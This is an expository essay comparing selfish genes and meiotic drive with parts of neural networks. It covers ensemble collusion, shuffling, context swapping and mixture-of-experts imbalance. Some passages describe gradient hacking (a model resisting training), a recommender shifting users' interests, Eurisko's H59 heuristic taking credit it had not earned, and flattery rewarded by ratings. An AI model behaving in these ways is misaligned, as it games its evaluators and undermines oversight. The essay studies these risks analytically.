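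A simpler explanation for the failure of joint training is that it turns the ensemble into one large model, which can overfit. In *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, Reeve and Brown (2018) studied ensembles trained with squared error in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. They measured how much an ensemble's predictions change when the training answers change. This sensitivity increases with β, fastest near 1. They proved that if the training answers contain any noise, some β below 1 gives a lower expected error than full joint training. The improvement can be tiny. On one of their six data sets, the best β was about 1 − 10⁻¹².

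The two explanations overlap, since a β below 1 limits both opposite shifts and the fitting of noise. But overfitting also explains why the size of the members matters. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, trained 256 tiny networks, each with only four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. Their error was 16.3 per cent with independent training and 10.5 per cent with joint training, close to the 10.2 per cent of a single network with the same total number of weights. Networks with four hidden units are too small to do the task well alone, so they benefit from dividing it up. With much larger networks on photographs in 100 categories, joint training gave the highest error:

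| β | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

In the jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member did well on its own and all the others did badly. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data always dominated at the end. Webb and colleagues averaged the members' raw scores, so one very confident member could determine the ensemble's answer, leaving the others almost no error to learn from. Members that have barely trained are a different problem from members with opposite errors, though Jeffares and colleagues treat this dominance as a symptom of collusion.

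Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with varying pressure towards or away from diversity and found the same dependence on size (*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, 2023). Rewarding diversity improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks and worsened 61 per cent of the ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.5 per cent with independent training, 71.1 per cent with the equivalent of β = 0.5 and 70.2 per cent with the equivalent of β = 0.9.

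The proposed explanation is that large networks already classify most images correctly and confidently. On those images, a member can differ from the others only by becoming less confident or wrong, and the others cannot compensate because their confidence cannot exceed 100 per cent. As expected from this explanation, large ensembles that predicted numbers rather than classes could still benefit from more diversity.

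Jointly trained ensembles therefore do collude, at least on numerical tasks. Collusion probably contributes to their poor results, but overfitting, dominance and the limits on probabilities may account for much of the difference on ImageNet. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says only that joint training can lead to collusion in some cases.

### Removing members at random during training

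If members collude because they can rely on each other's errors, removing some at random should discourage collusion. In an appendix, Jeffares and colleagues tested this with five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the ensemble jointly and applied dropout to whole networks instead of neurons, leaving out 0, 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members, chosen at random for each batch of images. The remaining members learned from the error of their averaged output.

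Removing members significantly reduced diversity only when Jeffares and colleagues removed a fairly large share of them. They take the reduced diversity as a sign of less collusion. The ensemble as a whole did not benefit, because its members became weaker on average, which cancelled the gain from reduced collusion. Jeffares and colleagues call the experiment a negative result.

The formula for the damage from removing members helps to explain the first finding. For squared error, it also gives the average loss that training minimises when k of the M members are present for each batch. That loss is the same as the blended loss with

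β = 1 − (M − k) / (k(M − 1))

so random removal acts as a penalty on diversity, much like dropout's penalty on neurons that cancel. Webb and colleagues credit a proof of this kind of equivalence to Reeve, Mu and Brown (2019), in *Modular Dimensionality Reduction*, and note that it depends on squared error. For five members, the values are:

| Members removed from each batch | Equivalent β |
|---|---|
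| None | 1 |
| One (20%) | 0.94 |
| Two (40%) | 0.83 |
| Three (60%) | 0.63 |
| Four (80%) | 0 |

Training with one member in five removed is still close to full joint training, which fits the finding that collusion fell only when a larger share of members was removed. These values apply only roughly to the CIFAR-10 experiment, because it used a classification loss.

The equivalence makes the second finding more puzzling, because a lower β gives more weight to each member's own error, which should make the members stronger. Jeffares and colleagues explain the members' weakness by comparing random removal to bootstrapping, in which each member trains on its own random sample of the examples. A member removed for a batch learns nothing from it. They call the two procedures exactly equivalent and cite earlier evidence that bootstrapping harms ensembles of deep networks.

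The comparison with bootstrapping is doubtful. An ordinary bootstrap sample is as large as the original data set, but it repeats some examples and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals for the whole of training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the set of absent members changed with every batch, so each member saw nearly all the images, but less often. Even when 60 per cent of members were absent, the chance that a member had missed a particular image every time was only about 0.6 per cent after ten passes through the data, and training could last for 80. The evidence on bootstrapping is also not clear enough to support the explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrapped deep ensembles had no advantage over simpler methods, even after adjusting for the number of different examples each member saw.

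Another possible reason the members were weaker is that each took fewer training steps. With 60 per cent of the members absent, a member trains on 40 per cent of the batches, so 80 passes through the data give it only as many steps as 32 passes normally would. Extending training to 200 passes would make up the difference. If the members were still weaker, the number of steps could not be the reason. A second useful comparison would be an ensemble trained with the blended loss at β = 0.63 and all members present, which would have roughly the same penalty on diversity but no missed batches.

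There is some evidence that the blended loss can prevent fragile dependence without reducing accuracy much. Webb and colleagues trained their 256 tiny networks with β at 0.99, which puts a 1 per cent weight on individual errors. The ensemble was as accurate as with full joint training, and it kept its accuracy even when they removed more than half of the members. The fully joint ensemble quickly lost accuracy as members were removed. The 1 per cent weight was enough for such small networks, but it would not be enough for the large networks in the other experiments, which did best with independent training.

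The appendix experiment is the most direct test of whether random removal suppresses collusion, and it gives limited support to the idea that it does. The evidence comes from one type of network on one data set, with five runs. Diversity is also an imperfect measure of collusion because it includes useful disagreement, some of which the removals may have eliminated.

### Why a shared reward is not enough

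Tying the success of the parts to the success of the whole, as fair segregation does for an allele and its carrier, is not enough to make the parts cooperate properly. The ensembles that colluded were the ones trained jointly, and joint training makes each member's success depend on the whole as fully as any procedure could, since all the members have the same loss and none can lower it at the others' expense.

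Independent training does not meet the condition, because a member can reduce its own error while increasing the ensemble's. Suppose two members predict 13 and 5 when the right answer is 10. Their average is 9, and its squared error is 1. If the first member moves to 10, its own squared error falls from 9 to 0, but the average falls to 7.5 and the ensemble's squared error rises to 6.25. This increase is temporary, because the second member also moves towards 10, and in the end neither depends on the other's mistakes.

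A shared reward therefore prevents a part from gaining at the expense of the whole. Parts can still depend on each other's errors, because that dependence does not harm the whole as long as all of them are present.

Fair segregation does not protect genes against this second problem either, but recombination often separates an allele from the only other allele that offsets its harm. A jointly trained ensemble has the same members at every step, so it is more like a chromosome that never recombines. Random removal changes which other members each member trains with, and this reduced the apparent collusion.

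Changing partners disrupts learning more in an ensemble than in an evolving population. An allele usually has many copies in a population, so when one individual lacks it, others are still testing it. SANE could also test many teams from its pool of neurons before breeding the best. An ensemble has only one copy of each member, so no other copy can learn what a member misses while it is absent.

Scoring each part separately avoids both the collusion and the missed batches, but it is rarely possible. It works for ensembles because every member attempts the whole task, so a good answer from one member is also a good answer for the ensemble. A neuron that detects edges gives no answer we could mark right or wrong, and an allele has no fertility apart from the organism that carries it. We can judge parts like these only by how well the whole does with them, so the number of different wholes they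 have been part of matters a great deal.

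## Shuffling data and environments

Shuffling the training examples changes their order but leaves each part of the network working with the same other parts. The order can still affect what the network learns, because each gradient step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

### Two batches in either order

Suppose a network with weights w takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the slopes of the two batches' losses at the starting weights, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices that describe how those slopes change as the weights change. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the step size. The slope for batch B has by then become roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the weights end at

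w_AB ≈ w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order they end at

w_BA ≈ w − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Both formulas leave out terms in η³ and beyond. By the product rule, H_B g_A + H_A g_B is the slope of the dot product g_A·g_B, so the average of the two results is

w − η(g_A + g_B) + (η²/2)∇(g_A·g_B)

The dot product is positive if a small step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other, and negative if that step raises the loss on the other. The last term moves the weights towards larger values of this product, so on average shuffling favours weights at which the same small changes lower the loss on both batches.

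The two orders differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), and averaging cancels this difference. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) identifies the difference as a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two movements depends on their order.

A network with a single weight can show both effects. Let the loss be w²/2 on batch A and (w − 2)²/2 on batch B, with w starting at 1 and η at 0.1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.9 and then 1.01, while the opposite order takes it to 1.1 and then 0.99. The later batch has slightly more influence, and the average of the two final weights is exactly 1.

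Now let the loss be 10 + w²/2 on A and 10 − w²/2 on B, with w starting at 3. The average loss is 10 for every w, so a step on both batches together would not change the weight. Separate steps take the weight to 2.7 and then 2.97 if A comes first, or to 3.3 and then 2.97 if B comes first. Both orders bring it closer to zero, where both slopes are zero and so no longer conflict.

This happens only because each batch appears exactly once. If the computer drew the two batches independently, it would sometimes draw A twice, which takes the weight to 2.43, or B twice, which takes it to 3.63. The final weight would average 3 over all four possible sequences, the same as its starting value.

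### Many batches, and the assumptions behind the theory

Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to a training set divided into m fixed batches. They averaged the result of one pass over every possible order of the batches. The averaged weights stay close to the path that infinitely small gradient steps would follow on a modified loss,

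L + (η/4m) · Σ‖gᵢ‖²

where L is the average loss and gᵢ is the slope for batch i. With two batches, this gives the same second-order term as the dot product above. The average of ‖gᵢ‖² equals the squared slope of the average loss plus the variance of the batch slopes around it. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole training set also penalises the squared slope, so what shuffling adds is the penalty on the variance.

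The penalty grows with the step size η, which may help explain why fairly large step sizes often give better test accuracy than very small ones. Smith and colleagues found that adding the penalty directly to the loss could improve test accuracy at small step sizes.

Their analysis describes the average over many orders, not a single training run. It also requires mη to be small, so that neither the weights nor the slopes change much during one pass. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) points out that the slopes often do change, because the curvature of the loss tends to grow during training until it is of the order of 1/η. Beneventano's analysis still assumes that the weights move little in one pass, but it allows high curvature. Shuffling then reduces the variance of the slopes mainly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In directions of high curvature,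 it behaves on average like drawing the batches independently. If the curvature is small everywhere, the analysis reduces to the result of Smith and colleagues.

The effect can be calculated exactly, with very few assumptions, in least squares regression, where the model is linear and the loss is a squared error. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) shows that the averaged weights can settle at a point that depends on the step size. For example, suppose the loss is 3w²/2 on batch A and (w − 4)²/2 on batch B. Gradient descent on both batches together would settle at w = 1, where the average loss is lowest. With shuffled batches and a step size of 0.1, the average weight settles at about 0.92, where the fit is slightly worse but the slopes of the two losses differ less.

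### Agreement between batches and collusion between parts

A group of neurons can be tightly co-adapted and still help on every batch, in which case the penalty on disagreement between batches does not push training to break the group up. If several parts were jointly tuned to a chance pattern in one batch, updates from other batches might work against that tuning, so shuffling could discourage it. But shuffling could also discourage a single neuron from being tuned to the same pattern.

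Shuffling does not suppress the simplest kind of learner collusion. If every member of a jointly trained ensemble adds an adjustable constant to its output, the joint loss has the same gradient with respect to each constant. Each gradient step therefore changes all the constants by the same amount, and no ordering of the data can change the differences between them.

### When the effects of order do not cancel

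A single training run uses one order, so it keeps some of the order-specific term. Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam (2026) prove a theorem in *Learning to Shuffle* that shows how to remove this term to second order in the learning rate η, for any number of batches. The procedure runs two passes from the same weights, one in the reverse order of the other, and averages the results. Each batch comes before every other batch in one of the two passes, so the order-specific terms cancel and only effects of order η³ remain. The method they tested reverses the order of some passes but doesn't average pairs, so its good results do not directly test the theorem.

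The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, can make order matter much more. Many optimizers, including the widely used AdamW, have momentum, meaning that each step also reuses part of the earlier slopes. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that with momentum the effect of order is proportional to η instead of η², because early slopes contribute to more steps than late ones. Over 16 steps with a common momentum setting, the first slope makes 81.5 per cent of its full contribution and the last makes only 10 per cent. Averaging over random orders still cancels this effect, because each batch is equally likely to come early or late.

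In one test, Sweeney trained a language model on each of two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders per mixture. At the largest step size, the mixtures' average losses differed by 0.0013, but changing only the order produced a standard deviation of 0.0042. Comparing one order per mixture would have led to choosing the wrong mixture about 44 per cent of the time at that step size, and 16.5 per cent of the time at the smallest.

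The order can also leave a trace in the weights. *Commutator Memory* (2026), also by Sweeney, trained language models for one small step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, in both orders. The Lie bracket, calculated from the original model, was enough to match the two resulting models to their training orders in 92 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing. The trace faded with further training.

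If every pass through the training data uses the same order, the effects of that order can build up. A hundred equal contributions in the same direction add up to 100 times one of them, but a hundred in random directions typically add up to only about ten times. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) tested this on a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, using only 0.3 per cent of the possible pairs. With a new random order for every pass, its test accuracy was 0.30 per cent after 5,000 passes. With each of two fixed orders, one of them chosen at random at the start, it reached 99.5 per cent, after 487 passes in one case and 659 in the other.

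On an easier version of the task, with a divisor of 97 and about a quarter of the pairs available for training, the network learned even with fresh shuffling, and it learned only about 20 per cent faster with a fixed order. Sorting the harder task's examples by their answers prevented learning. A repeated order can therefore help or harm learning, and shuffling removes most of its influence.

The effects in language-model pretraining appear more modest. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with several deliberate orders in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Ordering text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the largest model. Ordering by word frequency reduced accuracy on some other types, and no order brought a general improvement. *Measuring Task-Agnostic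 Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training. In models with 160 million parameters, changing only the data order left the broad pattern intact, though it may have caused slightly more variation than changing the starting weights.

### Documents in a fixed cycle

When a network trains on one document after another, it usually becomes worse at predicting the earlier ones. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Reawakening knowledge* that this forgetting can partly reverse if the documents repeat in a fixed cycle. They put 100 news articles in a random order and trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the sequence five times, keeping the order the same and taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. No two articles ever appeared together in the model's input.

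During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until the model had reached about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, more than half of the forgetting had disappeared. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. They measure it by

(highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the last training on it)

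If the loss on an article is 1 after training on it, rises to 3, and then falls to 2 before the article returns, the score is 0.5. When the other articles were shuffled in each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until training returned to it.

Larger models recovered more. In pretrained Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the score rose sharply between the 160-million and 410-million sizes. Models that started from random weights also recovered, but less. In another test with random starting weights, the model needed at least eight layers and a residual stream of at least 512 numbers to show a noticeable effect.

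The fixed order also gave a lower average loss on each article just before the model trained on it:

| Parameters | Fixed order | Shuffled in each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

These figures cover the second to fifth passes, so they measure how well a model predicts articles it has already seen, not whether it predicts new ones better.

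Two control experiments show how much of the order has to repeat. In one, Yang and colleagues used 25 articles, keeping the first and last in place and shuffling the other 23 in each pass. Some recovery on the first article remained, apparently because the same article always came just before it. In the other, they kept 20 articles in a fixed order but followed them in each pass with 20 to 100 random documents that were never repeated. Articles 2 to 20 still showed recovery, so recovery required neither a complete cycle nor a constant interval between repetitions.

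When the researchers reversed parts of the sequence, training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it. They therefore suspect that repeated training makes the model represent neighbouring articles more similarly, so that a gradient step on one also improves the other. This could explain the "anticipatory" effect without the model predicting which article comes next.

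Anticipatory recovery shows that a network can come to reflect a predictable order in its training data, but not that the network's parts collude. Yang and colleagues did not test whether any part depended on particular others, and the recovery lowers the loss of the whole model. The recovery also depended on taking repeated steps on each article. With one gradient step per article instead of ten, it disappeared at the usual step size and was slight at a step size ten times larger.

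Shuffling the data later may not fully erase the traces of an earlier order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a language model on six sets of facts, one after another, about famous people whose names had been replaced with invented ones. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for names the classifier had not been trained on. When the six sets were mixed from the start, the classifier did no better than guessing. But after the model had trained on the sets in sequence, 30 further passes over the shuffled mixture reduced the classifier's accuracy only to about 63 per cent.

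Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent exerts little pressure to remove distinctions that do not affect the loss. The opposite constants in a jointly trained ensemble persist for the same reason.

### Rotating learners through environments

Randomizing or rotating the recipients of an action's consequences is closer to fair segregation than shuffling data is. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, proposed such a method for learners that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users' choices. It could also become more accurate if its recommendations changed users' interests or drove some users away, making the remaining choices easier to predict.

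A learner trained only on its immediate results normally has no incentive to change its environment for later benefit. Population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, can create that incentive. A learner that has made its own environment easier scores well and is more likely to be copied. This process resembles natural selection in a way that gradient descent does not.

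Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner's reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. The researchers wanted the learner to consider only its current reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour and cooperating stands for an unwanted influence on the environment. Ordinary training produced defectors, but population-based training with large populations often produced cooperators, because constant cooperation earns more per step (0) than constant defection (−0.5).

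Their remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A cooperator still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner uses that copy next. Since population-based training compares the two learners, cooperating puts a learner at a disadvantage. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training.

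Swapping had a similar effect in a second test, where the learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made that prediction worse but removed the randomness from the other number at the next step. Population-based training often led learners to do this, and swapping largely prevented it.

The problem sometimes arose without selection between learners. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs of the game, although it was meant to optimise only the current reward. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and so overestimated the value of cooperating. Context swapping breaks this connection, and no run that used it ended with mostly cooperative behaviour.

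The method was less reliable in small populations. Ten learners, with selection after every step, still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. This may be because the rotation was fixed rather than random. When every learner moves one place at each step, each always follows the same neighbour. A cooperator then benefits its own copy if selection puts that copy in the place behind it, which is more likely among ten learners than among a thousand.

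Context swapping also failed in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it made learning worse. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, no learner returned to the same copy between selections. Krueger and colleagues blame differences that developed between the copies as their users changed, so that the best recommendations for one copy were no longer the best for another.

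Even where context swapping works, it differs from fair segregation in how it distributes benefits. Under fair segregation, an allele that improves its carrier's fertility shares the benefit equally with the other allele at its locus and can still spread, whereas a learner that improves its environment under context swapping passes the whole benefit to another learner. In the game, all the learners would do better if they all cooperated, but swapping prevents this. Swapping therefore suits cases where engineers want learners to gain nothing from changing their environment, whether the change is good or bad. Because it swaps environments between complete learners, it does not affect how the parts within each learner depend on each other.

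## Whether part of a network could behave like a driving gene

Co-adapted neurons and colluding ensemble members can make a network fragile, but they don't gain at the expense of the whole, as a driving gene does. Whether part of a network could do so is still largely conjecture.

### Elmore's comparison and the replies

In *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares meiotic drive to "gradient hacking", a hypothetical process in which a model, or part of one, influences how training changes it. Elmore distinguishes two forms. In the first, which Elmore compares to cancer, the model as a whole has goals and acts to protect them. In the second, which Elmore compares to meiotic drive, a group of weights resists change. The group needs no goals, because whatever training fails to alter is still there at the end. Elmore expects this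 second form mainly where training does not fully reach a part or where disturbing the part would raise the loss.

Elmore labels these ideas as speculation. The comparison is also loose, because a driving gene resists removal and becomes more common, whereas the part Elmore describes might only stay as it is.

Elmore regards recombination as the main defence against selfish genes, because it keeps alleles from staying together long enough to work as a group, and finds no direct counterpart to it in gradient descent. A commenter, niplav, was less sure, and suggested that dropout would probably let training change some pieces of a resistant part while leaving others untouched, so the pieces could not depend on each other. But dropout might also favour parts that have spare copies of their pieces, and these parts would be harder to remove.

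Both suggestions are conjectures. Spare copies can protect a co-adapted group from dropout, but gradient descent builds them only if they lower the loss. A useful mechanism could acquire copies this way, but a purely harmful one could not, so niplav's second suggestion applies mainly to parts that do something useful as well as something harmful. Dropout would also disrupt useful mechanisms as much as harmful ones, and developers of large language models now rarely use it.

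When a reader asked what the AI parallel to recombination would be, Elmore replied that there probably isn't one at present. Recombination needs matching copies of each chromosome, both within the organism and across the population, and a network's weights have nothing like that. Elmore thought the closest thing would be a mechanism that reshuffled circuits to stop them forming "cabals" that do not help reduce the loss.

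The lack of matching copies is also a problem for the idea of drive. A driving gene spreads at the expense of a rival allele, but a neuron normally has no rival version that could take its position. Enforced Subpopulations does have such rivals, because it keeps a separate pool of candidate neurons for each position, but it breeds neurons instead of adjusting a single network by gradient descent.

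### Drive in the Price equation

The Price equation helps to locate what would have to be present in training for drive to occur. It describes how the average of some characteristic, z, changes from parents to offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it as the sum of a selection term and a transmission term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here w is a parent's fitness relative to the average, and Δz is its offspring's z minus its own. The first term, a covariance, is positive if parents with a higher z leave more offspring. The second term is the average Δz, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring.

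To apply this to drive, let z be the share of an animal's two alleles that are drivers, and count its successful gametes as offspring. Suppose ten animals in a population of 100 carry one copy of the driver, so its frequency is 5 per cent. Ordinary animals leave ten successful gametes each, while carriers leave seven, 90 per cent of which contain the driver.

| | Fair segregation | Drive |
|---|---|---|
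| Selection term | −1.4 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |
| Transmission term | 0 | +2.9 percentage points |
| New frequency of the allele | 3.6% | 6.5% |

The selection term is the same in both cases because carriers lose the same amount of fertility. Drive appears only in the transmission term. As Price (1970) noted when he introduced the equation, that term is zero, apart from chance, if meiosis and fertilisation are random with respect to the gene.

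This division depends on treating the animal as the parent. If we treat each copy of an allele as a parent, its offspring are identical to it and the transmission term disappears. A driver copy then leaves 6.3 copies of itself, compared with an average of 4.85 for all alleles, and the whole increase counts as selection. Both descriptions give the same outcome, but describing drive as biased transmission makes sense only in relation to a larger whole that selection also acts on.

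Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity rather than a prediction. It can show where an effect like drive would have to appear, but not whether it occurs.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the same division to methods of training. Frank writes the change in a set of weights θ as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is the slope of performance, M rescales it, b is any systematic change that does not come directly from that slope, and ξ is random noise. Frank derives Mf from the selection term and b from the transmission term. In plain gradient descent, M is just the step size and b is zero.

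Evolution can have the same simple form. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that the biologist Russell Lande's standard equation for the evolution of average traits is gradient ascent. So evolution most resembles gradient descent when the transmission term is absent, and without that term there can be no drive.

### What a small gradient step excludes

A more direct argument comes from the effect of one gradient step on the loss. If a weight θᵢ moves a little, the loss changes by about the slope for that weight times the distance it moves. Gradient descent moves it by −η∂L/∂θᵢ, so the total change is

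ΔL ≈ −η Σ(∂L/∂θᵢ)²

Suppose a network has two weights with slopes of 3 and −1, and η is 0.01. The first weight moves down by 0.03, which lowers the loss by 0.09. The second moves up by 0.01, which lowers it by another 0.01.

Every squared slope is positive or zero, so no weight's own movement raises the loss, and neither does the combined movement of any group of weights. This rules out the most direct counterpart of drive, in which a part would gain influence through changes that made the whole network worse. A part can affect the slopes for other weights, because those slopes depend on the network's current output, but the resulting step still lowers the loss.

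With random batches, each step lowers the loss on its own batch but may raise it on others. If the batches are drawn independently of how any part behaves, the formula holds on average for the loss over all the training data.

The optimizers engineers use in practice often have a b term as well. It can come from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not this helps, or from momentum. Either can temporarily move a weight in a direction that raises the loss. But neither gives a part much opportunity for drive, because weight decay usually shrinks weights by the same fraction and momentum only repeats slopes that came from the same loss.

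Weight decay can remove parts that contribute nothing. Frank notes that weights end up close to zero if they improve performance only weakly. If each step shrinks weights by 0.01 per cent, the weights in a part that contributes nothing lose more than 99 per cent of their size in 50,000 steps.

### What the argument leaves open

The formula applies only to small steps. Suppose the contributions of two neurons should add up to 2, both start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 1, either neuron moving alone would reach exactly 2. When both move, their total is 4, and the error is as large as before. Real training may often take steps too large for the formula to be accurate, since the loss tends to become more sharply curved during training. But this kind of overshooting is a failure of coordination that benefits neither neuron.

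Flat directions in the loss are a more serious gap. If a small change to a part doesn't affect the training loss, gradient descent won't make it, so opposite errors can persist in a jointly trained ensemble. A part can also survive at a local minimum. For example, removing it might lower the loss from 2 to 1, while weakening it by half would raise the loss to 3. Gradient descent would not start removing it. Noise might carry the network across such a barrier, and Frank notes that noise dominates training where slopes are small.

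A part that survives in this way could count as selfish, but it differs from a driving gene, which can spread from a single copy. Under gradient descent, such a part has no way to grow at the network's expense.

The gradient may also not reach some parts of a network. Engineers sometimes freeze one part and train only the rest, which then adapts to the frozen part whether or not that part is helpful. A part can also receive no training because the network rarely uses it. This fits Elmore's expectation that resistance would be more common where training does not fully reach.

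The formula also treats the training examples as fixed. If the model's actions influence which examples come next, a step that lowers the current loss may lead to worse examples later. The recommender systems that change their users' interests are an example.

Finally, the loss may differ from what the designers want. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to rate flattering answers higher than accurate ones. If training rewards high ratings, parts that produce flattery will become stronger because they lower the loss. Those parts make the system worse from the designers' point of view, but there is no drive, and the process is closer to a breeder selecting for the wrong trait.

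Randomization can help with overfitting, but it cannot fix a loss based on ratings that all share the same error. Dropout would train many thinned versions of the chatbot to flatter, and shuffling would present the same misleading ratings in another order. Fair segregation has a similar limit, since it ties an allele's success to its carrier's fertility, whether or not that fertility is good for anyone else.

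### A heuristic that took credit

Competition for credit produced something like a selfish part in an early AI program that was not a neural network. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program, which looked for new ideas in subjects such as set theory, games and chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, which it could also create and change. Each heuristic had a score called Worth.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat at first could not see what made it so good. He then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

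H59 resembles a driving gene because it gained standing it had not earned. Like a driving gene that works alone, it did not need any particular partner, so changing the other heuristics would not have stopped it. Testing its marginal contribution probably would have stopped it, since nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the conjectures depended on H59.

Lenat found this type of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it.

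Ordinary neural network training already has such a separation. The program that calculates the slopes is outside the network, and the weights cannot rewrite it. SANE's neurons could not change how their program assigned credit either. A genome has no comparable protection, since genes produce the machinery of meiosis. This may be the most important reason to expect less drive in networks than in genomes.

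Lenat's account is a short anecdote without measurements, and he does not say that H59 made Eurisko's discoveries worse. In the discussion of Elmore's article, niplav gave H59 as an example of a part subverting the process that evaluates it, but knew of nothing similar in neural networks.

### Experts that compete for training

Mixture-of-experts networks come closer to having rival parts. In a transformer of this type, a layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small set of weights called the router. The router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process that token. This lets the network have many more weights without a proportional increase in computation.

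An expert that does not process a token usually learns nothing from it about the task, just as a neuron learns nothing while dropout has switched it off. But the router's choices depend on the experts' past success. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which experts with an early lead attract more tokens and so receive more training, which strengthens their lead, while other experts receive less and less. The paper argues that this imbalance is inherent to training the router on task performance, rather than a side effect of how engineers implement it.

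Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the process to two experts with scores r₁ and r₂. The router chooses between them at random, but favours the one with the higher score. The chosen expert's score then rises by an amount proportional to a, while both scores decay towards zero at a rate γ. If y is the difference r₁ − r₂, it changes on average as

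dy/dt = a · tanh(y/2T) − γy

where T, called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. The first term increases any existing lead, and the second reduces it. Near y = 0, the first is about ay/2T, so equal use of the experts is unstable when

a > 2γT

Suppose γ and T are both 1. If a is 1.9, any lead one expert has over the other disappears. If a is 3, one of the two identical experts ends up with about 93 per cent of the tokens, and only chance decides which one.

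Reversing the imbalance can be harder than preventing it. Kiselev adds a constant push towards one expert, which could represent a difference in how well the experts suit the data. With γ and T at 1 and a at 4, the leading expert keeps its lead until the push towards the other exceeds about 1.07.

This model assumes the feedback instead of deriving it from a loss. An expert's score rises because the router chose it, regardless of how well it performed. Kiselev therefore also trained small networks, including one with two experts that classified handwritten digits. A bias towards one expert made the network use the two less equally and lowered test accuracy, while a penalty on unequal use reduced both effects. Kiselev deliberately made the experts too small to do the task well alone. He notes that with larger experts, one could do the whole task and the imbalance would hardly matter. Because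 he imposed the bias from outside, these experiments show that imbalance can be harmful but don't show that it arises by itself.

A dominant expert meets part of the definition of a selfish part. It can gain influence through chance early in training, and the network may end up performing worse than one that used all its experts. But it is less like a driving gene than like an established firm whose competitors never had the chance to grow. The router usually sends more inputs to the expert because it currently performs better, so using it more can lower the loss at each step. Removing it would immediately make the network worse, and the network might improve only after the less-used experts had trained in its place.

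### Noise and load balancing

*Robust Experts* (2025) lists noisy routing among the ways to keep a few experts from receiving most of the inputs. During training, the router adds small random numbers to the experts' scores, so experts with slightly lower scores are sometimes chosen and can improve.

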